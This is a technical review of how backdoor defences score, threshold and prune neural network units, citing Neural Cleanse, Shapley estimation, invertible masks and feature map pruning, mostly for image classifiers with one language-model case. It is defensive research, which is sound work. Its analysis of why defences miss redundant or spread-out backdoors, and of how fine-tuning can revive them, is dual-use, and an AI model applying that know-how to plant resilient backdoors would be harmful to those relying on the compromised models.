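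*Pruning by Explaining* avoids rescaling by using layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's output backwards through the layers. The total is the same in every layer, so the scores are already on a common scale. However, each score is a unit's share of the output, which is closer to a measure of its contribution than of its response.

### Flagging a fixed share of the units

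The simplest cut-off is a fixed share of the units, such as the top 20%. Iwahana and colleagues used the top 20% when they tested *Fine-Pruning* and the top 15% for another defence. A fixed share flags the same number of units whether the backdoor uses five or two hundred, and just as many in a clean network.

Iwahana and colleagues also pruned 20% of the neurons, chosen by their own proxy for TAC, without any retraining. On CIFAR-10, this left an ASR of 0.3% for the input-dependent trigger, 37.7% for BadNets and 87.6% for Lira, an attack with learned, nearly invisible triggers. Some of this spread may come from the proxy rather than the cut-off, but pruning a share that works for one attack can still fail badly for another.

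The choice of share also affects TAC coverage, the overlap between the units that a proxy ranks highest and those that TAC ranks highest. Two unrelated rankings will overlap by about 20% when the share is 20%, and completely when it is 100%. High coverage is therefore impressive only when the share is small.

### Pruning until clean accuracy falls

Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer one channel at a time, starting with the channels least active on clean inputs, and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

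| Network | ASR before pruning | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 99% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% |

(The traffic-sign attack has no single target class, so its ASR is the relative loss of accuracy on triggered signs.)

The pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed channels that were inactive on all inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed channels that only the trigger activated, and ASR collapsed once between 68% and 82% of all channels were gone. Clean accuracy fell only when pruning reached the channels that ordinary inputs use. A defender without the trigger cannot see the collapse in ASR.

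An accuracy budget therefore limits the harm to the network but does not measure whether the backdoor is gone. Pruning continues long after the backdoor has disappeared if the ranking is good, and may stop before the backdoor is gone if the ranking is bad. The budget also requires enough clean images to measure accuracy reliably. An accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.7 points when measured on 2,000 images but 3 points on 100, so a fall of 4 points on 100 images could be partly chance.

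The rule was still in use in 2026, when *Temporal Poisoning* applied it to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The method removes about 1% of a layer at a time, starting with the neurons that fire least on 2,000 clean samples, and stops once clean accuracy has fallen by 4 points. Xu and colleagues also used clean accuracy to decide how far to lower their activation threshold.

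### The layer mean plus u standard deviations

Zheng and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each layer. If $\mu$ is the mean of the scores in the layer and $s$ is their standard deviation, they prune every channel that scores above

$$\mu + u\,s .$$

They apply this cut-off to a score that is computed from the weights alone and meant to track TAC, but the cut-off works for any score. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) uses it with a score that combines several measures of each filter. Unlike a rule that flags a fixed share of units, this cut-off can leave a layer untouched. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 0.13% of them lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so $u = 3$ would flag about six of VGG-16's 4,224 channels even in a clean network.

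Zheng and colleagues used $u = 3$ on CIFAR-10 and $u = 5$ on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered $u$, ASR usually collapsed well before clean accuracy began to fall. For the blended image, any value from 3 to 5 worked about equally well, but the workable range was much narrower for the clean-label attack. The best value also depended on the network: a value of about 9 was best for VGG-16 but did not work for the others. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 in general.

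Iwahana and colleagues got much worse results with $u = 3$. For the image warp on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, Zheng and colleagues had reported a clean accuracy of 94.1% and an ASR of 0.6% after pruning. Iwahana and colleagues got 10.2% and 100%, as would a network that assigns every image to the target class. On ResNet-50, a deeper network, average clean accuracy over six attacks fell from 92.2% to 50.4%. The two groups trained their networks differently, and a bad score could cause such a failure as easily as a bad cut-off, but in either case $u = 3$ is not a safe default.

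### Why the rule misses large groups

The rule also has a blind spot that none of these papers derives, but a short calculation shows it. Suppose that $m$ of the $K$ channels in a layer share one high score and the rest share one low score. Write $p = m/K$ for the share of high-scoring channels and $g$ for the gap between the two scores. The mean lies $pg$ above the low score, so the high group lies $(1-p)g$ above the mean. The standard deviation is $g\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The distance of the high group from the mean, in standard deviations, is therefore

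$$\frac{(1-p)\,g}{g\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} = \sqrt{\frac{K-m}{m}} .$$

The gap $g$ cancels out, so the strength of the group's response doesn't matter. The rule flags the group only if this distance is greater than $u$, which requires $m/K < 1/(1+u^2)$. For $u = 3$, the limit is one tenth, so in a layer of 512 channels the rule flags every channel in a group of 51 but none in a group of 52.

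| $u$ | Smallest share that the rule misses | Largest group it can flag among 64 channels | Among 512 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 6 | 51 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 2 | 19 |
| 9 | 1.2% | 0 | 6 |

In a layer of $K$ channels, a single channel's score can be at most $\sqrt{K-1}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is 7.9 for $K = 64$. The first two convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 64 channels each, so with $u = 9$ the rule can't prune anything there, whatever the scores are.

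Real scores don't take just two fixed values, so the rule may catch part of a large group. But the same limit holds for any set of scores. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of them can lie $u$ or more standard deviations above the mean. How often this limit matters depends on how many units a backdoor uses, which varies with the trigger.

The limit also applies when Iwahana and colleagues standardise one number per class to find the target class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so no value can be more than $\sqrt{9} = 3$ standard deviations from the mean, and their two most extreme values were −2.91 and −2.92. No value on CIFAR-10 could reach the threshold of −3.5 that they chose for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

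The blind spot disappears for any group smaller than half the layer if the median replaces the mean and the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) replaces the standard deviation. But if most units have nearly the same score, the median absolute deviation is close to zero and tiny differences look large. *Temporal Poisoning* had this problem when comparing classes, and required the deviation to be at least 5% of the median.

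### Significance tests and clean networks

A significance test checks whether a unit's response could be due to chance. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* applies the Mann–Whitney U-test, which compares two sets of values by their ranks, to each neuron. With 512 neurons and the usual 5% level, about 26 would pass by chance even if none responded to the trigger. A stricter level fixes this, but with enough inputs even a negligible response becomes significant. In that paper, some neurons passed the test although their activation levels did not differ much.

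A clean network is a more direct comparison, since any score it produces is a false alarm. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes this comparison for language models, although it scores possible trigger words, not units. It sets the cut-off at the largest score from clean models used for nothing else in the method. This cut-off flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models trained at a different speed, which scored 5% and 6% above it. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a size typical of clean models removed both false alarms.

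For one of the language models, the cut-off came from a single clean model. If a cut-off comes from $N$ clean models, a new clean model that is no different from them has a $1/(N+1)$ chance of scoring higher than all of them. That is one in two for a single model and still one in seven for six. A researcher who plants backdoors can train more clean networks to lower this chance, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious network often has no clean ones to compare it with.

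## Does a high score mean that the unit causes the backdoor?

A trigger produces a wrong answer in two stages. It changes the activations of some units, and those changes then raise the score of the target class. TAC measures only the first stage. A unit can respond strongly to the trigger and still have little effect on the answer if later layers give it little weight. It can also just pass on a signal that an earlier unit detected.

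Papers on backdoors often treat response and contribution as the same thing. Zheng and colleagues wrote only that TAC reflects the trigger's effect on a channel. Iwahana and colleagues describe TAC as a measure of each neuron's contribution to the attack's success. *UNIT* presents the shift in certain neurons' activations as the cause of the misclassification. Both of these later descriptions may be right about particular units, but checking them requires a separate measurement.

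### Contribution at the latent layer

The contribution of a latent neuron has an exact value, because only a linear step separates it from the class scores. Take an image of class $y$, and let $w_{t,i}$ and $w_{y,i}$ be the weights that the final classifier gives neuron $i$ for the target class and for the true class. The margin $m$ is the target's score minus the true class's score. It is negative when the network prefers the true class, and the attack has to make it positive. If the trigger changes the output of neuron $i$ by $\Delta h_i$, the margin changes by

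$$\Delta m = \sum_i (w_{t,i} - w_{y,i})\,\Delta h_i .$$

The classifier's constants cancel, and each neuron's term in the sum is its contribution. Suppose that three neurons respond to the trigger like this:

| Neuron | Change in activation | Weight difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.9 |

Neuron 1 has the highest TAC but accounts for only 14% of the rise in the margin. Neuron 2 accounts for slightly more than 100% of the rise. Neuron 3's change lowers the margin, so undoing it would make the attack a little stronger.

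The formula is linear, so it also holds for averages. A neuron's average contribution over all images of one class is its weight difference times its signed TAC on that class.

The contribution also depends on the image's true class. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.2 for "bird", −0.8 for "truck" and 0.2 for "dog", and the target is "bird". Its weight difference is 1.0 for trucks and zero for dogs, so the same response helps to get trucks classified as birds but doesn't change the margin between "bird" and "dog". The target also has to outscore every other class, so a network with ten classes has nine margins for each image.

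Contributions add up in the margin but not in the ASR, which counts only whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the margin on the clean image is −2 and the trigger raises it to 0.9, so the attack works. Undoing neuron 1's change leaves a margin of 0.5, and the attack still works. Undoing neuron 2's change instead leaves −2.1, which stops the attack. But if the clean margin is −2.6, the trigger raises it only to 0.3, and undoing neuron 1's change lowers it to −0.1, which also stops the attack.

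### Detectors and relays in earlier layers

Before the latent layer, ReLUs lie between a unit and the class scores, so the unit's effect depends on what other units do. For any single input, though, each ReLU either passes its value on or blocks it, so the network reduces to a set of weighted sums. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this to trace "active paths", which are chains of weights from the input to the output through units with non-zero activations. A unit on such a path may respond to the trigger only because an earlier unit did.

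Suppose a channel in the second layer detects a patch and a channel in the fourth layer copies its signal. Both have a high TAC, and switching off either one stops the attack. A researcher can tell them apart by restoring one channel's clean activation and watching the other. Restoring the detector removes the copy's response, but restoring the copy doesn't change the detector's.

Høyheim and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network with three hidden layers that classifies computer traffic as benign or malicious. They removed the backdoor by deleting only weights between the inputs and the first hidden layer, and the network still worked on normal traffic. This fits the idea that the later units were relays, but it is weak evidence because any trigger has to enter through the first layer.

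### Removing or restoring a single unit

The most direct test of contribution is to set a unit's activation to zero, run the triggered images again, and see how far the ASR or the margin falls. *PBP* (2024), a defence for malware classifiers, similarly defines a neuron's "backdoor sensitivity" using the network's backdoor loss after pruning that neuron. It finds that the trigger generally shifts the activations of the 20% most sensitive neurons in each layer. This suggests that the neurons that contributed most also tended to respond to the trigger, but it doesn't show that the strongest responders contribute most.

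Setting a unit to zero removes its whole activation, including the part unrelated to the trigger. Suppose a latent neuron always has an activation of 5 and a weight difference of 1. Setting it to zero lowers the margin by 5, which may well stop the attack, even though the neuron's TAC is zero. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) avoid this in *Neuron Shapley* by replacing a unit's output with its mean over a set of validation images, which correctly gives the constant neuron a score of zero.

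With the trigger available, a researcher can be more precise and replace the unit's triggered activation with its activation on the clean version of the same image. This undoes only what the trigger changed. At the latent layer, the fall in the margin is exactly the contribution in the table above. In earlier layers, the test has two weaknesses:

- The later layers receive a mixture of clean and triggered activations that no real image would produce, and they may react to it in unusual ways.
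- Restoring a relay can lower the margin as much as restoring the detector, so the size of the fall doesn't show where the network recognises the trigger.

### Gradient times activation change

Testing units one at a time is slow. For VGG-16, restoring each channel in turn means running the images through the network 4,224 times. A gradient gives an estimate for every unit from a single backward pass:

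$$c_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\,\Delta a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation and $\Delta a_i$ is the change that the trigger causes. For a channel, the products are summed over the positions of its map.

The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a trigger can cause a large one. Suppose a unit's activation rises from 0 to 4, and the next unit outputs $\max(0, a-3)$, which adds directly to the margin. The first unit's true contribution to the margin is 1. On the clean image the gradient is 0, so the estimate is 0. On the triggered image the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 4. This is likely to matter for backdoors, because units that are dormant on clean inputs block the gradient in this way.

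Averaging the gradient over the whole path from 0 to 4 solves the problem in this example. The gradient is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 1 for the last quarter, so the average is 0.25 and the estimate is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Averaging requires several backward passes instead of one.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) tests how units affect the output without using the trigger. It searches for changes to the neurons that increase the network's errors on clean images, and treats the neurons most sensitive to these changes as suspect. Zheng and colleagues compared this method with pruning by their own weight-based score, which estimates how sensitive a channel is to the input. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, their method left an average ASR of 2.8%, and the adversarial method left 18.2%. They argue that sensitivity to the input is closer to the essence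 of a backdoor. However, most of the gap comes from a BadNets attack that moves every class to the next one, and without that attack the averages are 3.1% and 6.9%. Both methods also have to estimate the trigger's effect without the trigger, so the comparison can't show whether response or contribution is the better guide when the trigger is known.

### How redundancy hides both units

Suppose the trigger raises units A and B from 0 to 3 each. Later layers add the two activations, cap the sum at 3, and add the result to the margin. (ReLUs can do this, since $z - \max(0, z-3)$ equals $z$ up to 3 and stays at 3 after that.) The margin rises by 3, and either unit alone could produce the whole rise.

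| Measure | Unit A | Unit B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Removing or restoring one unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient on the triggered image × change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient on the clean image × change | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Restoring only A changes nothing because B still supplies the full 3, and vice versa. Testing one unit at a time would therefore suggest that neither causes the backdoor, although restoring both removes its entire effect. The gradient on the triggered image also misses both units, because a small change in either leaves the sum above the cap.

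Redundancy can also hide units when there is no cap, if the researcher measures only the ASR. If the clean margin is −2 and two latent neurons each add 3, removing one of them lowers the margin from 4 to 1. The attack still succeeds, so the ASR doesn't change. Recording the margin as well is an easy way to catch this.

A network's redundancy depends partly on its training. Ghorbani and Zou trained a face classifier with dropout, which switches off random filters during training, and found it more robust to the removal of its most important filters than the same network trained without dropout. Removing the top 30 filters still destroyed its performance. They did not test backdoors, but an attacker who controls training could presumably use dropout to spread a backdoor over more units.

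### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. In a network, the players are the units and the winnings can be the margin or the ASR. Write $V(S)$ for the result when only the units in the set $S$ are working, and $N$ for the set of all $n$ units. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}} .$$

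This is the same as switching the units on one by one in a random order, recording how much unit $i$ adds when it is switched on, and averaging over all orders. In the example with the cap, whichever of A and B comes first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1.5. Ghorbani and Zou point out that this is the only way to divide the total that gives zero to units without any effect, gives equal shares to interchangeable units, and, when several performance measures are added together, gives each unit the sum of its shares under the separate measures.

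Shapley values do not show how many units must be removed to stop the attack. Suppose instead that the margin rises by 3 only if A and B are both active. Each unit again gets 1.5, but removing either one stops the attack, whereas the redundant case requires removing both.

Computing exact values is infeasible for a real network because the number of subsets doubles with every unit, so researchers sample random orders of the units. For a network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter. Ghorbani and Zou reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters by concentrating the sampling on filters near the boundary of the top group.

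Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, applied the method to backdoors, dividing the ASR among the neurons. They removed neurons one at a time, in many different orders, and more often placed neurons that already looked important near the start. With 50 orders, 46 of their top 50 neurons were among the top 70 in a reference run with 5,000 orders. For Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm, also with 50 orders, the figure was 27. On German traffic signs, the estimation took just under ten minutes.

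Another problem with sampling is that a network soon stops working when it loses random units. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (2023) reports that removing a small number of neurons reduces both clean accuracy and ASR to nearly zero. The attack then fails because the whole network fails, so a neuron needed for every task can look like part of the backdoor.

Guan and colleagues stop going through each ordering of the neurons once the ASR falls below a threshold such as 20%. This saves time, but the resulting scores describe neurons in a nearly intact network and are no longer true Shapley values. They ignore the remaining neurons in that ordering instead of giving them zeros, because zeros would lower the scores of important neurons that happened to come late. For a defender with no clean images, they also compute a second set of values for clean accuracy, and prune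 neurons that matter to the ASR but not to accuracy.

There is some direct evidence that measures of contribution find important units better than the size of the response does. Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters that Inception-v3, a large image classifier, needs to recognise a given class, such as zebras or police vans. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy on that class more than removing those with the largest response, the largest weights or the largest effect when removed alone. Shapley values also outperformed neuron conductance, a measure built on averaged gradients. Accuracy on "carousel" fell to 8% after removing the 20 filters with the highest Shapley values, and to 40% after removing the 20 with the highest conductance. However, these tests used ordinary classes in clean networks, and they measured response as the size of a filter's activation,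 not the change that a trigger caused.

### Removing groups of units

A researcher can check a ranking by removing the top units together, which also reveals the effect of redundant units if the ranking includes them all. Guan and colleagues did this in ten settings, covering five attacks and both VGG and ResNet networks. They needed to prune about 1% of the neurons, compared with about 25% when pruning by activation on clean images. After pruning and brief fine-tuning on one clean image per class, the attack success rate was below 1% in every setting.

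It made little difference whether they computed the scores with the real trigger or with a reconstruction:

| Setting | ASR before | ASR after, real trigger | ASR after, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| Image warp, traffic signs | 98.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Glasses, face recognition | 100% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

With the real trigger, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points in one setting and by at most 1.1 points in the others. This is strong evidence that a small group of neurons was necessary for these backdoors, but not that each neuron in the group was.

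Pruning by a reconstructed TAC gave much worse results. Iwahana and colleagues reconstruct TAC as the smallest shift in the latent outputs that sends every clean image to the target class. After pruning the top 20% of neurons, as described earlier, they fine-tuned the network on clean images in a second experiment. They also tried fine-tuning without pruning, in which they added the reconstructed shift to the latent outputs of clean images and trained the network to give the correct class anyway. The table shows the average ASR over six attacks:

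| Dataset | Pruning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Fine-tuning against the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.02% | 47.87% | 2.43% |
| German traffic signs | 34.95% | 58.66% | 2.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.84% | 0.17% | 0.41% |

Pruning may have worked poorly because the backdoor's effect is spread over more than 20% of the neurons. If the trigger adds 12 to a margin of −5 and the pruned neurons supply 6 of the 12, the remaining 6 still raises the margin to 1, so the attack succeeds.

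### When fine-tuning brings the backdoor back

The CIFAR-10 averages before and after fine-tuning are almost the same, but the ASR of individual attacks changed greatly in both directions. Fine-tuning raised the ASR from 37.74% back to 100% for BadNets and lowered it from 87.60% to 26.02% for Lira. On traffic signs, pruning appeared to have removed the BadNets backdoor, with an ASR of 0.30%, but fine-tuning raised the ASR to 98.81%.

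The fine-tuning images were clean and could not have taught the network the trigger again, so much of the backdoor must have survived the pruning. The earlier layers probably still recognised the patch and passed the signal to latent neurons that remained. When fine-tuning adjusted the weights to recover clean accuracy, it may have strengthened the link from those neurons to the target class. A low ASR straight after pruning therefore shows that the pruned neurons were necessary for the backdoor with the weights as they were, but not that the network can no longer detect the trigger.

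On Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, fine-tuning removed nearly all of the backdoor that pruning had left. This is hard to credit to the score, because the comparison does not include ordinary fine-tuning without pruning. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR of the blended image from 99.7% to 1.0%, but left that of BadNets at 99.3%.

Better agreement with TAC did not reliably lead to better pruning either. Iwahana and colleagues report that their reconstruction agrees with TAC on the top-ranked units more closely than earlier scores do. They compared pruning by this reconstruction with Liu and colleagues' pruning of the least active neurons, using the same pruning share and fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, pruning the least active neurons left an average ASR of 19.57%, against 47.87% for the reconstruction. The reconstruction did slightly better on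 traffic signs (58.66% against 65.36%) and far better on Tiny ImageNet (0.17% against 33.35%).

Fine-tuning against the shift worked well on all three datasets, which suggests that the reconstructed TAC contains useful information that pruning does not use. Pruning uses the scores only to choose which neurons to switch off, while fine-tuning uses the size and sign of every neuron's change. But the good results do not prove that the individual scores are accurate. When Iwahana and colleagues used the shift for a randomly chosen class at each training step, the average ASR was still only 4.73%, 4.24% and 3.94% on the three datasets. They suggest that the random choice sometimes hit the target class, but Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so this would happen in only about one step in 200. Some of the benefit probably comes from making the network robust to shifts in its latent outputs in general.

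The comparison does not include pruning by the real TAC, which would help to separate errors in the reconstruction from the limits of TAC. The 46.02% on CIFAR-10 is therefore evidence against pruning 20% of the latent neurons by this proxy, but only weak evidence against TAC.

### Learning the set of units directly

Scores rank units one by one, but a defender needs a set of units whose removal stops the attack. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) optimises the set directly. A mask multiplies each channel's activations by a number, and zero turns the channel off. The method learns a mask that should remove the backdoor and an inverse mask that should keep the backdoor but remove the network's normal abilities.

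Each channel has two learned values, $a$ and $q$, both between 0 and 1. The mask and its inverse are

$$a' = \sigma\bigl(k(a - 0.5)\bigr) + q\,\sigma\bigl(k(0.5 - a)\bigr), \qquad \bar a' = \sigma\bigl(k(0.5 - a)\bigr) + q\,\sigma\bigl(k(a - 0.5)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a large $k$ makes it almost a switch.

| $a$ | $q$ | Mask | Inverse mask | Role of the channel |
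|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 0 | On | Off | Normal task |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | Off | On | Backdoor |
| Either | Near 1 | On | On | Shared by both |

The shared channels matter because a backdoor uses many of the same parts of the network as ordinary recognition. Without them, every channel would have to serve either the backdoor or ordinary recognition, and each group of channels would have to work without the other.

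The defender has no trigger, so the method has to create substitutes. It uses clean images to find channels that the normal task needs. It then searches for a small change to each image that changes the full network's answer and makes the inverse-masked network give the same new answer. Because the inverse mask has removed channels for the normal task, this search tends to find changes that work through the backdoor. The method then adjusts the masks so that the masked network classifies the altered images correctly, and repeats the search and the adjustment.

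Optimising a mask handles redundancy better than testing single units. If units A and B can each carry the attack, a mask that removes only A leaves the altered images misclassified, so removing B as well improves the objective. The inverse mask also tests whether the suspected channels, together with the shared ones, are sufficient for the backdoor, which ordinary pruning does not test.

Dunnett and colleagues tested the method on eight attacks, four kinds of network and three datasets. These are the median results with 100 clean images per class:

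| Method | ASR | Clean accuracy lost | Triggered images recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible mask | 4.2% | 6.5% | 78.8% |
| Pruning the least active channels, then fine-tuning | 12.4% | 0.4% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 16.7% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning only) | 3.3% | 0.0% | 84.5% |

The last two columns are relative to the network's original clean accuracy. "Recovered" means that the network classifies a triggered image correctly. This is a stricter test than a low ASR, because a network damaged by pruning can stop predicting the target class and still misclassify the image.

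With two clean images per class, the invertible mask left an ASR of 5.6%, versus 29.5% for the next-best pruning method, but it reduced clean accuracy by 17.3%. The mask was also less effective against blended images and against SSBA, an attack that generates a separate trigger for each image. The results depended on how well the substitute triggers matched the backdoor. The ASR after pruning was lower when the network classified more of the altered images as the attacker's target class. A defender cannot check this without knowing the target class.

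A learned mask does not identify every unit that takes part in a backdoor. If an attack needs two channels at once, removing either one is enough to stop it, so the optimisation can leave the other on. That channel may still respond to the trigger, and the backdoor may work again if later training replaces the removed channel.

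## Can the score be computed when the trigger is unknown?

A defender without the trigger can try to find a substitute and score the units with that. The substitute is a small change that makes the network assign every clean input to the same class, as the real trigger would. It can be a pattern on the image or a shift in the activations. The defender usually doesn't know the target class either, so the search has to cover every class.

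### The smallest patch that forces each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a possible trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which gives every pixel a colour, and a mask $m$, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. The mask sets how far the pattern covers the image:

$$T(x) = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta .$$

For each class $k$, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

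$$\sum_{x} \ell\bigl(f(T(x)),\,k\bigr) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1 ,$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the network's answer is from $k$. The L1 norm of the mask is the number of covered pixels if every value is 0 or 1. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so that the mask stays small but more than 99% of the clean images still end up in class $k$.

Making a clean network classify every truck as a bird requires drawing something bird-like, which takes many pixels. A backdoor needs no more pixels than the real trigger has, so the target class should have an unusually small mask. To find it, Wang and colleagues divide each mask's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. (For normally distributed data, the constant makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations.) They flag any class whose mask is smaller than the median if the result is above 2.

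They tested this on six backdoored networks. Four had learned a white-square trigger through BadNets poisoning: a digit classifier, a traffic-sign classifier and two face recognisers. The other two were face recognisers backdoored by the Trojan attack, in which the attacker picks neurons in a trained network, designs a trigger that excites them strongly, and retrains the network. The smallest mask was more than 3 below the median in all six, and less than 2 below it in the clean versions.

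Flagging is less precise when there are many classes. In the network trained to recognise 1,283 people from YouTube videos, the rule flagged the target and 23 classes that were not targets. A normal distribution would put about 29 classes that far below the median, although the clean version of this network had none. Searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours. Stopping each search early, then finishing only the most promising ones and a random sample, cut this to 1.3 hours.

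The backdoor must also need a smaller change to the input than it would ordinarily take to make the network predict the target class. On 32×32-pixel images of traffic signs, the target class no longer stood out once the trigger, a white square, was larger than 14×14 pixels.

### Pruning with the reconstructed trigger

Wang and colleagues can use the reconstructed trigger to rank the latent neurons by how differently they respond to clean and triggered inputs, then prune those with the largest differences first, as Tan and Shokri describe. They stop once the reconstructed trigger no longer works.

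In the traffic-sign network, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the ASR of the real trigger to almost zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 points. The digit classifier and the smaller face recogniser required pruning between 10% and 30% of the neurons. In the YouTube network, clean accuracy had fallen from 97.55% to 81.4% by the time ASR was down to 1.6%. Its latent layer has only 160 neurons for 1,283 people, so the neurons that carry the backdoor are also important for classifying clean images. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead avoided this loss of accuracy. In all four BadNets networks, it reduced ASR to below 1% by removing at most 8% of the units, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points.

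The need to prune 30% of the latent neurons is surprising, because the attack still worked when Wang and colleagues kept only the top 1% and set all the others to zero. The top neurons were therefore sufficient for the attack but not necessary. This is an example, in a real network, of the redundancy problem from the previous section.

Pruning failed on one of the Trojan networks, whose trigger is a square covering 7% of the image. With 30% of the neurons switched off, the reconstructed trigger worked on 10.1% of images, but the real one still worked on 87.3%. A defender who could test only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

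The reconstructed trigger was more useful for retraining. Wang and colleagues put it on a fifth of a small set of clean images, kept the correct labels and trained for one pass. This reduced the real trigger's ASR to 6.7% or less in all six networks. In the four BadNets networks, retraining on clean images alone left an ASR of at least 93%, so the reconstruction clearly made the difference. In the two Trojan networks, clean images alone reduced the ASR to 10.9% and 0%, so the success there is weak evidence that the reconstruction was good.

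### How many units the two triggers share

Wang and colleagues also compared the top 1% of latent neurons responding to the real trigger with the top 1% responding to the reconstructed one. They measured the overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either. The table also shows how much the reconstructed trigger raised the activation of the neurons that respond most to the real trigger, as a share of the increase caused by the real trigger.

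| Network | Size of real trigger | Size of reconstruction | Share of the real rise | IoU of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12 | 85% | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 | 87% | 0.89 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 23 | 84% | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171 | 68% | 0.78 |
| Trojan, square | 3,481 | 311 | 40% | 0.10 |
| Trojan, watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 45% | 0.12 |

The sizes are the L1 norms of the masks. In the Trojan networks, the search found a trigger six to eleven times smaller than the real one, in a different part of the image. An IoU of 0.10 means that about a fifth of each list appears in the other. This is far more than the 1% expected by chance, but pruning by one list would miss most of the other. The success rates did not reveal the problem, because every reconstructed trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images. The figure for YouTube faces is unreliable, because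 1% of 160 neurons is only one or two.

*CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison but reconstructed the trigger differently, starting from the neurons. It uses gradients to find the few neurons in each layer that most affect the network's error, links them into a path, and adjusts the path step by step to increase their influence. In a backdoored network, paths from different starting images tend to converge on the same one, and the gradient of that path with respect to the pixels gives the trigger.

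Jin and colleagues found that in four backdoored AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10, more than half of the ten most critical latent neurons under the recovered triggers were also in the top ten under the real triggers. Six shared neurons out of ten would be an IoU of 0.43, between the BadNets and Trojan results in the table. They tested only one architecture, and a top-ten comparison doesn't show whether the rankings agree below the top ten, as a defender who prunes 30% of a layer would need.

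### A separate perturbation for every feature map

Instead of looking for one trigger, Huang and Bu (2023), in *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor*, build a different perturbation for each channel. For channel $k$ and a clean image $x$, they compare the channel's feature map on $x$ with its map on a slightly altered copy $x'$:

$$L_k = \left\| F_k(x) - F_k(x') \right\|_2^2 .$$

This is the square of the distance that Zheng and colleagues average to get TAC, with $x'$ in place of the triggered image. The copy starts with some random noise because the gradient of $L_k$ would be zero if the two images were identical. The method then follows the gradient to increase $L_k$, changing each pixel of the original by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

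The altered images go through the whole network, and the channel's score is the network's accuracy on them. A lower score makes the channel more suspicious. Huang and Bu remove the lowest-scoring 1/64 of all channels and fine-tune the network on a tenth of the training data.

The perturbation comes from the channel's response, but the score is closer to a measure of contribution, since it depends on how the answer changes when the channel is excited. The reasoning is that exciting a backdoor channel sends images to the target class. However, the score counts errors towards any class, so a channel that is essential for recognising trucks can look just as suspicious. Checking whether the errors fall mostly in one class would help to separate the two. The score may also miss dormant channels, because if the maps come from after the ReLU, a dormant channel has zero gradient and a change of 1/255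 can easily leave it at zero.

The results on CIFAR-10 were nevertheless good:

| Attack | ASR before | Fine-tuning alone | Feature map pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 97.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Blended image | 99.95% | 95.6% | 6.4% |
| SSBA | 98.8% | 71.6% | 2.9% |
| Image warp | 98.8% | 22.3% | 1.4% |

The repair reduced the average ASR to 2.86% across these four attacks and a fifth, and lowered average clean accuracy from 92.65% to 92.13%. The average ASR after repair was 0.25% on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, and 0.32% on traffic signs.

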